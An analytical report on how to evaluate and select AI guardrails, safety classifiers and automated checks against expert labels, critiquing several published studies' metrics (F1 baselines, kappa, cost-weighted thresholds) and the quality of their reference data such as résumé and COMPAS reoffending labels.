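|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Best fixed combination | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mean cut-off | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Sample cut-off | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Bernoulli toss | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| *Label every case positive (own calculation)* | *0.667* | *0.667* |

The mean cut-off deserves more attention than the article gives it. It doesn't use individual cases' labels, yet it ties with the best of all 128 combinations to two decimal places. One would expect this tie if the instructions mostly changed how readily GPT-4o gave one label and had little effect on how well it distinguished between cases. One would also expect it if many combinations score about the same, but Das Antar and colleagues don't report scores for the other 126 or so.

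F1 equals accuracy when a model gives the positive label to exactly half of a balanced set, because its false positives and false negatives are then equal in number. If GPT-4o labeled close to half of each set positive under the selected combinations, it was right about roughly 68% of the résumés and 63% of the defendants (own calculation), compared with 50% for guessing.

### A baseline that ignores every case

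An F1 score means little without knowing what a trivial rule would score. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, work out that figure for many agreement measures. For F1, the best rule that ignores the cases is to label all of them positive. With P positives among M cases, recall is 1, precision is P/M, and

F1 = 2P/(P + M).

In a balanced set, P is half of M, so F1 is 2/3, or 0.667. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if a classifier has no information about individual cases, its expected F1 keeps rising as it labels more of them positive. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) extends the result to every classifier that ignores its input.

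If Das Antar and colleagues computed F1 for the positive class, as is usual, GPT-4o without guardrails scores below this baseline in both experiments. The best fixed combination in the résumé experiment exceeds it by about 0.01, but nothing in the reoffending experiment does, including the Bernoulli toss.

van de Bijl and colleagues call such a result a major warning sign, though it doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing. On a standard set of heart-disease records, they found that two common machine-learning methods also fell short on this measure. The trouble lies partly in F1 itself, which in a balanced set rewards a model for saying "positive" too often. Take a model that flags 65.5% of positive cases and 34.5% of negative ones. Its accuracy is 65.5% and its F1 is 0.655, just under the baseline. Now make it readier to say "positive", with its discriminability unchanged, until it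 flags 86.4% and 61.8%. F1 rises to 0.696 while accuracy falls to 62.3% (own calculations). The gap between 0.65 and 0.68 in the résumé table is smaller than that, so the F1 scores alone can't show that the guardrails made GPT-4o a better judge of résumés.

The interpretation of these results depends on which version of F1 the researchers used, which they do not state. Some analysts compute F1 once with each label as the positive one and average the two scores. On that version, labelling everything positive scores only 0.333 and a fair coin scores about 0.5, and every published figure is comfortably higher than either. The researchers also do not state which label they counted as positive, and Lipton and colleagues point out that swapping the labels can change the score a great deal. A table of true and false positives and negatives for each rule would answer both questions.

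### Why random switching should not win

Most surprisingly, the last three published rows show higher scores for rules that leave more to chance, and the Bernoulli toss beats the best fixed combination by 0.03 in both experiments. Das Antar and colleagues explain that a fixed combination ignores variation between individual records, whereas their method draws a fresh set of guardrails for each one. But the draw ignores the record's contents, so a strong résumé and a weak one have the same chance of getting any given prompt.

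Switching of this kind cannot, in expectation, beat the best fixed combination. The proof is short, and the version below is the report's own.

Let TP_g and FP_g be the numbers of true and false positives to expect when combination g is on for every case. Since TP + FN = P, the F1 score computed from these counts is

F(g) = 2TP_g / (P + TP_g + FP_g).

Suppose that a rule uses each combination g with probability p_g, whatever the case. Its expected counts are then weighted averages of the counts for the separate combinations, so

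F(mixture) = Σ p_g · 2TP_g / Σ p_g (P + TP_g + FP_g).

Let F\* be the highest F(g) among the combinations. For every g, 2TP_g is at most F\* × (P + TP_g + FP_g). Multiplying both sides by p_g and summing over g shows that the mixture's numerator is at most F\* times its denominator, so F(mixture) ≤ F\*. The same argument with the lowest F(g) and the inequality reversed shows that F(mixture) is at least the lowest F(g).

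Suppose 50 of 100 cases are positive. Combination A yields 40 true positives and 20 false positives, for an F1 of 0.727. Combination B yields 30 and 20, for an F1 of 0.600. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss yields 35 and 20 on average, for an F1 of 0.667.

The step about weighted averages is a standard result. Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues prove it for any number of labels in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022), and *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) gives the two-label version. Narasimhan and colleagues also show that for ratio measures such as F1, a designer doesn't need randomness even when choosing from all possible classifiers.

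The proof does not cover the averaged version of F1, because that version adds two ratios with different denominators. "Always high" and "always low" each score 0.333 on it, while choosing between them by coin toss scores 0.5. This exception is too narrow to explain the résumé result, however. Mixing could raise 0.68 to 0.71 only if some fixed combination were at least 71% accurate while giving the same label to about 80% of the résumés, or 75% with generous rounding (own calculation). The method instead searched for combinations that give each label half the time.

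### Where the reported gain might come from

If mixing can't produce the gain, the first thing to check is the choice of baseline. Finding the best fixed combination with GPT-4o would have taken all the queries that the surrogates were meant to save, 935,680 of them for the defendants. The researchers do not state whether they chose the baseline with the surrogate. If they did, they ranked combinations whose true scores may differ by a few hundredths using a model that disagrees with GPT-4o on about one label in eleven. They could easily have chosen a baseline that was not the best fixed combination.

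Randomness in GPT-4o's answers is another possible explanation, since the researchers report neither the temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary) nor the number of runs. Over thousands of records, though, independent chance variation would move F1 by a standard deviation of less than 0.01 per run (own calculation). It could explain part of a gap of 0.03 but probably not all of it, let alone twice. Differences that affect a whole run could have a larger effect. For example, the order of the instructions matters, and the researchers may have kept it fixed for the baseline but shuffled it for the random rules. The provider may also have updated the model between runs.

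The article doesn't contain enough detail to decide among these. Whichever is right, the proof implies that if 0.71 is a real and repeatable score, at least one of the 128 fixed combinations must score 0.71 or more with GPT-4o (assuming F1 for the positive class). The developer would do better to find that combination.

The developer would also avoid prompts that contain the deliberately wrong instruction without the research findings it contradicts. In the trial tosses for the résumé experiment, the wrong instruction came up "on" 32.7% of the time and the findings came up "off" 34.8% of the time, so about one applicant in nine would face such a prompt (own calculation). It is hard to see why the rule that produces these prompts should score highest if, as Das Antar and colleagues report, adding the wrong instruction makes the match worse.

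### What the researchers claim, and the limits they state

Das Antar and colleagues conclude that their method identifies useful guardrails, rejects distractors and brings GPT-4o closer to expert expectations than the model alone. Das Antar repeats the last of these claims in the AIhub interview. The published scores show an improvement over the model alone for every rule, although the smallest is 0.01 and the researchers give no margins of error. The stronger claim, that choosing guardrails at random for each record outperforms the best fixed set, cannot be relied on without the missing details.

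The researchers acknowledge that they played the part of the developer themselves and that no résumé reviewers or criminal justice experts helped assess the results. According to the interview, they plan to work with such experts.

The researchers also did not analyse the results for individual cases or demographic groups. They chose F1 over fairness measures because their reference sets were already balanced across gender and ethnicity. However, error rates can still differ between groups when the reference set is balanced. An overall accuracy of 68% could mean 75% for one group of applicants and 61% for another of the same size. The stated aim of the résumé experiment was equal opportunity regardless of gender or ethnicity. Separate scores for each group would have tested this most directly, and the researchers already had the data to compute them.

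## Choosing safety classifiers and automated checks by expert labels

Safety classifiers are easier to compare than guardrail instructions. Each classifier can be tested separately, so a developer with ten candidates needs ten runs over the reference set, whereas testing every combination of ten instructions would take 1,024. Classifiers also output labels directly, so nobody has to extract them from prose. The usual scores compare each output with the reference label for the same prompt, so a classifier can't score well just by flagging the right number of prompts.

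The developer runs every candidate on the same labelled prompts and replies, then compares the candidates on recall, false positive rate and F1. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks the text. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so the same classifier at a different threshold counts as a separate candidate.

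### Three published comparisons

In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared their classifier, ExpGuard, with fifteen existing tools on 2,275 test cases from finance, medicine and law. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts around technical terms, so the harm is hard to see without knowing the field. One is a question about how to obscure "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in the value a lender assigns to an asset.

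Three language models from different companies labelled each case, and the researchers kept a case only if at least two models agreed on the category of harm or agreed that it was harmless. Several of the researchers, who have worked in banking, then checked the labels of the 964 financial cases. No expert checked the medical and legal cases, which make up 58% of the set.

ExpGuard scored an F1 of 93.3% on prompts, against 84.4% for WildGuard, the next best tool. On responses, ExpGuard scored 92.7%. Choi and colleagues stress that this is 15.3 points above WildGuard, but the best rival on responses was Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which scored 87.2%, 5.5 points below ExpGuard. ExpGuard also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on specialist cases that they generated in much the same way as the test cases. When they left these specialist cases out of its training, its score on prompts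 fell to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard's. Its score on responses fell only to 92.0%, so something else must explain most of its lead on responses.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 cases in eight domains. They collected over 150 policy documents, such as platform rules and guidance from bar associations, and used GPT-4o to extract more than 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote cases that break each rule, along with safe cases on the same topics. Experts contributed by writing the policies. Each label comes from the instruction that produced the case, so it is wrong whenever the model failed to write the kind of case requested.

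No guardrail scored highest in every domain. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian had the highest F1 in finance (90%), law (80%) and education (80%), while a guardrail built on GPT-4o had the highest on social media. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 66% on posts in online communities but 5% on cases drawn from the EU AI Act. The ranking changed again when Kang and colleagues added adversarial text to unsafe cases that the five leading guardrails had all caught. The larger Granite Guardian missed 93% of the altered cases, while WildGuard missed 20%.

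Harsh and colleagues drew their 79,331 prompts from four public collections. Human annotators labelled about 15% of them. For another 85%, the label depends on Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer: a prompt counts as unsafe if the highest of seven scores exceeds 0.5. On most of the set, then, a classifier scores well by agreeing with Perspective API. Choi and colleagues tested Perspective API on their own prompts, and its F1 was 0.3%. The two sets test different things, since a polite request for help with fraud can be harmful without containing toxic language.

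Harsh and colleagues based these automated labels on the average toxicity of each prompt and the text that followed it in the original collection, but they gave the classifiers only the prompt. Some apparent errors may therefore be correct classifications of harmless prompts that had toxic continuations.

Qwen Guard had the highest recall in this comparison, but it also flagged about 46% of the safe prompts (own calculation). Nemotron Safety had the highest F1 (76%), and ShieldGemma had the highest precision (82%). A classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 70.7% on this set, and eight of the fourteen classifiers scored lower than that (own calculation).

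### Where the rankings agree and differ

Kang and colleagues also tested all seven open-source classifiers that Choi and colleagues compared with ExpGuard on prompts. The table gives their F1 scores in percent, with ExpGuard's figures for prompts only.

| Classifier | Finance, ExpGuard | Finance, Poly-Guard | Law, ExpGuard | Law, Poly-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 76.4 |
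| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 84.8 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 78.7 | 64.6 | 74.2 | 62.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74.3 | 49.6 | 67.5 | 44.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 73.1 | 48.2 | 75.5 | 25.9 |
| Llama Guard | 66.3 | 23.7 | 65.9 | 11.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 2.8 |

In finance, the guardrails rank in the same order on both sets, apart from a tie at the top, even though two teams built the sets by different methods. The scores match much less closely. In law, the order also changes, and Aegis-Guard-Defensive trails WildGuard by 2 points on one set and 24 on the other. A developer can use such tables to make a shortlist but can't expect the same scores in use.

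The overall winners are harder to compare because ExpGuard, Qwen Guard and Nemotron Safety each appear in only one of the three comparisons. Choi and colleagues did not test Granite Guardian, and Harsh and colleagues tested a different version of it, which scored slightly below WildGuard on F1.

The researchers also recommend different measures. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. Kang and colleagues report recall, false positive rate and F1, because a classifier that flags too much makes a system refuse harmless requests. Choi and colleagues report only F1.

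Ranking classifiers by recall alone can select one that flags nearly everything. On Poly-Guard's law cases, Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall, 87%, but its F1 was only 62%. If both scores come from one pool with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, it must have flagged about 92% of the safe ones (own calculation). The smaller Granite Guardian flagged 74% of the unsafe cases and, by the same calculation, about 11% of the safe ones.

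### How the mix of cases decides the winner

F1 has a different weakness: it depends on how many of the test cases are harmful. Suppose that classifier X has a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.10, while classifier Y has 0.85 and 0.01. (The figures in this example and those that follow from it are the report's own.) With π for the harmful share of cases, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

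F1 = 2πr / [π + πr + (1 − π)f].

When half the cases are harmful, classifier X has an F1 score of 0.94 and classifier Y has 0.91. When 1% are harmful, the same classifiers score about 0.17 and 0.60. Among 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, X catches 98 and wrongly flags 990, so over nine in ten of its flags are mistakes. Y catches 85 and wrongly flags 99. The two have equal F1 scores when about 37% of cases are harmful, and Y scores higher when the share is smaller.

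Half of Poly-Guard's set is harmful, and 55% of the prompts used by Harsh and colleagues are unsafe. A public chatbot may receive a far smaller share of harmful messages. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on that share, as long as the harmful and harmless messages are each similar in kind to those in the test. A developer can therefore take these two rates from a balanced test, estimate the harmful share of real traffic, and recalculate F1 with the formula.

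Harsh and colleagues changed the mix of safe and unsafe prompts by varying the toxicity score above which a prompt counts as unsafe. Qwen Guard ranked first on F1 with a cut-off of 0.3, which made 91% of the prompts unsafe, but tenth with a cut-off of 0.7, which made 24% unsafe. They describe the rankings as stable, which is true of the leaders on recall but not on F1. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the mix, because moving the cut-off also changes which prompts count as unsafe.

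Kumar and colleagues recommend weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless cases, weighted by the number of cases of each kind. They argue that this suits real traffic, where most requests are harmless. When 1% of messages are harmful, though, the harmless cases determine almost the whole score. X scores 0.94 and Y scores 0.99, but a filter that passes every message scores 0.985, which is higher than X even though the filter catches no harmful messages.

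### Pricing the errors and setting the threshold

None of these measures takes account of how bad each error is. Let a missed harm cost C_m and a wrongful block C_b, in whatever units the developer likes. The expected cost per message is

π(1 − r)C_m + (1 − π)f·C_b.

Among the 10,000 messages, 1% of which are harmful, X catches 13 more harmful ones than Y but wrongly blocks 891 more harmless ones. X is therefore better only if missing a harmful message is at least about 69 times (891/13) as bad as blocking a harmless one. If half the messages were harmful, X would be better whenever a miss was more than 0.7 times as bad as a wrongful block. The next table gives the weighted total of errors for 10,000 messages at the 1% rate, counting each wrongful block as 1.

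| | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 992 | 1,010 | 1,190 |
| Y | 114 | 249 | 1,599 |
| No filter | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The best choice is different in each column. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should install neither classifier. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Y is best and X is slightly worse than no filter. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, X is best, despite its F1 of 0.17. That ratio might be justified for a filter that catches advice about suicide, but it would not be for one that catches mild swearing.

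Harsh and colleagues' argument for recall rests on the harm that errors cause, but ranking by recall alone gives no weight to wrongful blocks.

The same costs determine the threshold. Suppose that a score is calibrated, so that 30% of the texts with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Passing a text that is harmful with probability p costs p·C_m on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)·C_b. The developer should block when

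p > C_b / (C_b + C_m).

If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is about 0.01 instead of the usual 0.5.

Tuning the threshold to maximise F1 also sets how heavily a missed harm counts against a wrongful block, even if nobody states it. Lipton and colleagues prove that for calibrated scores the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. If the highest F1 is 0.60, the threshold is 0.30, which would be right for a developer who considers one missed harm as bad as 2.3 wrongful blocks (own calculation).

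Few developers can use the formula directly. Kang and colleagues point out that several commercial filters return no score, and that nobody has clearly shown that the probabilities inside classifiers built on language models are calibrated. Calibration also depends on the share of harmful content in the data. A score of 0.5 that is accurate on a balanced set corresponds to a probability of about 0.01 when 1% of traffic is harmful (own calculation). A safer method is to try a range of thresholds on the reference set, record recall and the false positive rate at each one, and put these rates into the cost formula along with the share of harmful traffic expected in use.

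Developers can count Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as either safe or unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues scored it both ways. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe raised recall from 47% to 84% and lowered precision from 89% to 69%. The false positive rate rose from about 7% to 46% (own calculation). Qwen Guard ranked first on recall when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and tenth when they counted as safe. If 1% of traffic were harmful, the stricter setting would wrongly block about 104 more messages for each additional harmful one it caught (own calculation).

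### When Cohen's kappa helps

Two labellers who both call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time, whether or not they can recognise harm. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each labeller kept the same output shares but assigned the labels at random, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows its value for X, Y and two trivial filters (own calculations).

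| | Half harmful: accuracy | F1 | Kappa | 1% harmful: accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Y | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Flag everything | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pass everything | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Kappa helps identify filters that give every item the same label. A filter that passes everything is 99% accurate when 1% of items are harmful, and one that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set, but both have a kappa of zero. Kappa also suits comparisons between two labellers when neither is the standard, because swapping them doesn't change its value.

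Kappa still depends on the share of harmful examples in the test set. X's kappa falls from 0.88 to 0.15 between the two sets, so kappas from test sets with different harmful shares aren't comparable. Kappa also doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. At 1% harmful, Y has the higher kappa, but Y is the wrong choice for a developer who considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a wrongful block.

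Choi and colleagues infer that their medical and legal labels are reliable because, on the financial cases, the language models' labels agreed with the experts' with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. If half the prompts are harmful, a kappa of 0.89 means that the labels differ on about one prompt in eighteen (own calculation). Errors at that rate could easily change the ranking of classifiers that score within a few points of each other. The experts started from the models' labels and may have hesitated to overturn them, which would have raised kappa. The models may also be less accurate on medical or legal cases than on financial ones.

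### Deciding whether a model may replace expert labellers

A high kappa still doesn't tell the developer whether a model labels as well as another expert would. Experts disagree with one another, so a model that matches them imperfectly may be no worse than a colleague. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed *The Alternative Annotator Test* to answer this question. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same sample of cases, and works as follows:

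1. Set one person aside.
2. On each case, compare how well the model and that person agree with the remaining people. Whichever agrees better wins the case, and both win if they tie.
3. Calculate the share of cases that the model wins and the share that the person wins.
4. Test statistically whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the time and money that the model saves, so it can be larger when the people are costly experts.
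5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that three doctors label 100 replies. Against the first doctor, the model wins 88 cases and the doctor wins 94, with 82 ties counted as wins for both. The model is 6 points behind. It easily passes with an allowance (ε) of 0.2 but fails with 0.1, because 100 cases are too few to rule out a true gap of more than 10 points (own calculation). The outcome depends on how much accuracy the developer is willing to trade for savings, so the developer should fix ε before seeing the results.

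The test would suit the medical and legal parts of ExpGuard's set. A few doctors and lawyers could label a sample, and the result would show whether the three language models do as well as one more professional. Passing would not show that the professionals are right, because the test compares the models only with the professionals' labels.

### Selecting among written checks

Developers also write narrow checks for a single application, such as "the summary contains no patient names" or "the reply is under 200 words". Some are ordinary code, and others ask a language model a yes-or-no question. A language model can write dozens of these checks in minutes, so the hard part is deciding which to keep.

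*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) selects checks as a set. It starts with a developer's past edits to a prompt, since an edit such as "keep it under 100 words" usually responds to something that went wrong. GPT-4 turns the edits into candidate checks. The developer then labels some outputs as good or bad, and the system treats an output as bad if it fails any selected check.

Coverage is recall for the whole set of checks, and the false failure rate is its false positive rate, with bad outputs as the positive cases. SPADE solves the following problem, where F′ is the selected set:

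minimise the number of checks in F′, subject to coverage(F′) ≥ α and false failure rate(F′) ≤ τ.

A developer who can't quantify the harm from errors can still set the two limits. Shankar and colleagues used α = 0.6 and τ = 0.25 for nine applications, each with about 75 labelled outputs. A developer at a start-up labelled the outputs for one application, and the researchers labelled those for the other eight.

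The limit on false failures has to apply to the whole set of checks because false failures accumulate. In the start-up's application, which suggests outfits, 67 of the 106 candidate checks each had an acceptable false failure rate, but together they wrongly failed 88% of the good outputs. If 67 independent checks each failed 3% of good outputs, the set would fail 87% of them (own calculation). SPADE met both limits with three checks, which caught 60% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 24% of the good ones.

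The smallest set that meets the coverage limit is chosen using only the failures that someone has labelled. In an email-writing application, one check caught every bad output in the sample, so a check for a rarer fault would have seemed unnecessary, even though that fault might appear later. Shankar and colleagues therefore offer a second version that also penalises leaving out a check unless a selected one makes it redundant. For example, checking that a list has at least two items makes it unnecessary to check that the output is a list. In the outfit application, this version kept 40 checks, with a coverage of 62% and a false failure rate of 22%. It uses GPT-4 to identify redundant checks, and about 82% of the redundancies GPT-4 reported were real. The extra checks are kept in case someone needs them, and the only support for them from the labels is that the set stays within the limit on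 false failures.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, involve the user earlier. In their tool, EvalGen, GPT-4 proposes criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Meanwhile the user marks outputs with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check with the highest alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

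alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / [coverage + (1 − FFR)].

The user can also set a ceiling on the false failure rate (FFR). Alignment doesn't depend on the share of bad outputs, which makes it steadier than F1 but also means it doesn't reflect how rare harm is. X would score higher than Y on alignment, 0.94 to 0.91, for any mix of messages (own calculation).

A thumbs down applies to the whole output and doesn't identify the criterion that the output failed, so a perfect check for one criterion can score worse than a random check. Suppose 10 outputs are bad, but only 2 of them because they are too long. A perfect length check has a coverage of 0.2 and no false failures, so its alignment is 0.33. A check that fails outputs at random half the time has an alignment of 0.5. With the 20% ceiling on false failures that the researchers used in their user study, the best random check scores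 0.32, just below the length check (own calculations). The ceiling is therefore essential, and grades for each criterion would be better still. Four of the nine practitioners in the study asked to give them.

The researchers graded every output from two applications, then compared EvalGen with SPADE on both. EvalGen was given only 16 of the grades for each application. For product descriptions, EvalGen chose 4 checks and caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE chose 9 and caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. For medical records, both caught 33% of the bad outputs, EvalGen with 3 checks and SPADE with 5. The main difference between the systems was that people had approved EvalGen's criteria, so its gain on product descriptions probably comes more from that approval than from the selection formula. Even the best available match was poor in both applications. Two thirds of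 the bad medical summaries would have passed the checks, and a common fault in the bad summaries was the inclusion of personal information.

Sixteen grades is also a very small sample. If five to eight of those outputs are bad, changing one grade can move a check's measured coverage by 12 to 20 points (own calculation). The practitioners did change their grades, because reading more outputs changed their idea of a good output. They rated how well the selected checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, giving scores from 1 to 6 with an average of 3.8.

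## What the expert reference must be

A wrong label in a reference set lowers the score of a guardrail that handles the case correctly and raises the score of one that repeats the mistake. The size of this problem depends on where the labels come from and what kind of mistakes they contain. Das Antar and colleagues say that labels should come directly from experts or record real-world outcomes that experts have validated, but neither of their own reference sets clearly meets that standard.

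### Who labelled the résumés

Das Antar and colleagues describe the résumé labels as the work of professional evaluators, but Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who collected the data, report that they made the better and worse résumés themselves. Their paper, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, describes a field experiment on racial discrimination in hiring. The two economists answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 applications from invented people, gave the applicants White-sounding or African American-sounding names at random, and counted the callbacks. They also varied the quality of the résumés to find out whether good credentials helped both groups equally.

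The researchers took real résumés from two job-search websites and removed the names and contact details. Within each occupation, they sorted the résumés into high-quality and low-quality groups based on work experience, career profile, gaps in employment and skills. They call this sorting "admittedly subjective". They then widened the difference by adding credentials to the high-quality group, such as volunteering, a foreign language or an honour. A "high" label therefore reflects both their opinion of a résumé and the credentials they added to it. Their description of the procedure mentions no outside evaluators.

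Several details of this procedure affect what a match with the labels means. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each résumé with others for the same kind of job, whereas GPT-4o was given one résumé at a time and had to judge what counted as "high" without that comparison. They kept the added credentials modest so that applicants would not look overqualified, so even a careful recruiter might get some of the labels wrong. They also gave email addresses almost exclusively to the high-quality applicants, so a model could match many labels just by checking for one. An email address may have suggested computer skills in 2001, but a recruiter would learn almost nothing from it today.

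The two labels are evenly split because Bertrand and Mullainathan usually answered each advertisement with two résumés of each kind. The Bayesian score's target of one half therefore comes from this mailing plan rather than from an expert's estimate that half of the applicants were good. The 4,870 labels also rest on fewer than 4,870 separate judgements, because the same résumé could go out under different names.

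The labels also have strengths. Bertrand and Mullainathan sorted the résumés before they assigned any names, so prejudice about an applicant's name can't have influenced the labels. The sorting also captured something employers cared about, since among résumés with White-sounding names, the higher-quality ones received nearly 30% more callbacks. But a developer who selects guardrails with these labels is matching their outputs to two economists' procedure for making an experiment convincing, and three of the candidate instructions largely restate that procedure.

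Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, show how to get labels from people who hire. They asked employers to rate invented résumés and told them that the ratings would determine which real job seekers they would be matched with, so an employer who rated carelessly could miss a good candidate. They also asked separately how much the employer wanted to hire the candidate and how likely the candidate was to accept, which a single label for "quality" can blend. Employers with a stake in the result are more likely to report their preferences honestly, but those preferences may still be unfair. A developer who wants equal treatment would still have to check whether the ratings differ between groups of applicants with the same credentials.

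### What an arrest record measures

Das Antar and colleagues also call the outcomes in their reoffending experiment "expert labels", but each label records whether the police arrested the defendant again within two years, not an expert's judgement of the defendant.

Missed offences and wrongful arrests do more damage because they don't affect everyone equally. Suppose 40% of the defendants in each of two districts reoffend, and the police arrest 70% of the reoffenders in the first district and 50% in the second. The records then show reoffending rates of 28% and 20%. A guardrail that matches the records perfectly will lead the model to treat people in the first district as more dangerous, even though the difference comes from policing (own example). Collecting more records would make these rates more precise but would not correct the bias.

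Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the Broward County data and similar collections contain many measurement biases and errors, and that researchers who use them as a benchmark can say little about real outcomes in criminal justice.

The data also contain too many reoffenders because of a processing mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) examines how ProPublica's journalists built the file of 7,214 defendants that Das Antar and colleagues started from. A study of reoffending within two years should include only people whom the county assessed at least two years before the records end. The journalists applied this cut-off to defendants who had not reoffended but not to those who had, so the file contains over 40% more reoffenders than it should. Barenstein corrects the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

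This kind of error hardly affects a case-by-case score, because the additional defendants really were arrested again. Barenstein found little change in false positive rates, false negative rates or accuracy. But it would mislead a developer who matches output shares. With the uncorrected file as the target, the best guardrails would make the model predict reoffending for about 89 more defendants per thousand than the corrected rate implies (own calculation). Das Antar and colleagues avoided this particular error by up-sampling, but if that set the rate to one half, their target is even further from the corrected rate of 36.2%.

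The researchers also treat arrests as expert opinion when they interpret their results. They suggest that instructions to ignore gender and ethnicity may pull the model away from the decisions of criminal justice professionals, who may legitimately consider such context. They can't test this with their reference set, because it contains no decisions by these professionals. A judge's decision to release a defendant may be sound even if the police later arrest that person, since the judge also has to weigh the seriousness of the likely offence and the harm of detention. A developer would need judges' decisions about the same defendants to find out whether guardrails bring a model closer to judges.

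Whether arrest records are a good reference depends on what the system is meant to predict. Rearrest is the right outcome for a police department that wants to predict how many arrests it will have to process, but the same data can be a poor reference for another system.

### Cases with two reasonable labels

Sometimes a case has no single right label. An expert may think that a reply about medication is acceptable if the reader is a nurse and unacceptable if the reader is a teenager, and the labelling instructions may not mention the reader. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. The article is about judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Developers choose judges the same way they choose safety classifiers, by comparing their labels with human ones.

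Most labelling tasks use forced choice, where the expert must pick one option even if two seem reasonable. The alternative is a response set, in which the expert marks every option that could reasonably apply. With "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the options, there are three possible response sets, because an expert can also mark both. Under forced choice, an expert who would mark both has to pick one, and different experts may pick different options.

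Suppose that of 100 replies, 30 are clearly unacceptable, 50 are clearly acceptable, and experts consider either label reasonable for the other 20. When forced to choose, the experts call these 20 acceptable. Guardrail A passes all 20 doubtful replies and misses 5 of the clearly unacceptable ones. Guardrail B flags all 20 doubtful replies and labels all the clear ones correctly.

| | Matches the forced choices | Gives a label the experts find reasonable | Decides correctly if doubtful replies must be blocked |
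|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Guardrail B | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Forced choice selects A, although B never gives a label that the experts would reject. A is the better choice if the developer wants to let doubtful replies through. But that is a policy decision, and here the experts made it by accident because they couldn't mark both options on the form.

Guerdan and colleagues compared the judges that different agreement measures would select, based on how well each judge would decide which outputs to block and estimate how common a property such as toxicity is. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), reported a figure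 of 34% from an experiment in which five models rated toxicity. Both figures are worst cases, and some tasks showed no loss. On one logical inference task, selecting by Cohen's kappa gave the same judge as testing the judges directly on the job.

The losses arise because judges and people choose differently when in doubt. Guerdan and colleagues measured how often a judge that had chosen the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this proportion ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. In the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one version of KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the proportion of summaries that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

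However, the researchers simulated the human response sets, because the existing data sets contained only people's forced choices. They assumed various proportions of raters who would have accepted both options, within the range they had found among the judges. When the assumed proportion was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure performed almost as well as response sets. Whether a developer would lose anything close to 31% therefore depends on how often real experts would accept both options, which the researchers did not observe.

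That best forced-choice measure was a different form of KL divergence from the one Das Antar and colleagues use. For each item, Guerdan and colleagues compared the distribution of several people's ratings with the distribution of a judge's repeated ratings, then averaged the divergences over the items. A judge therefore can't score well by matching the overall totals while rating the wrong cases. Putting the human ratings first, as P in D(P‖Q), worked better than putting the judge's ratings first.

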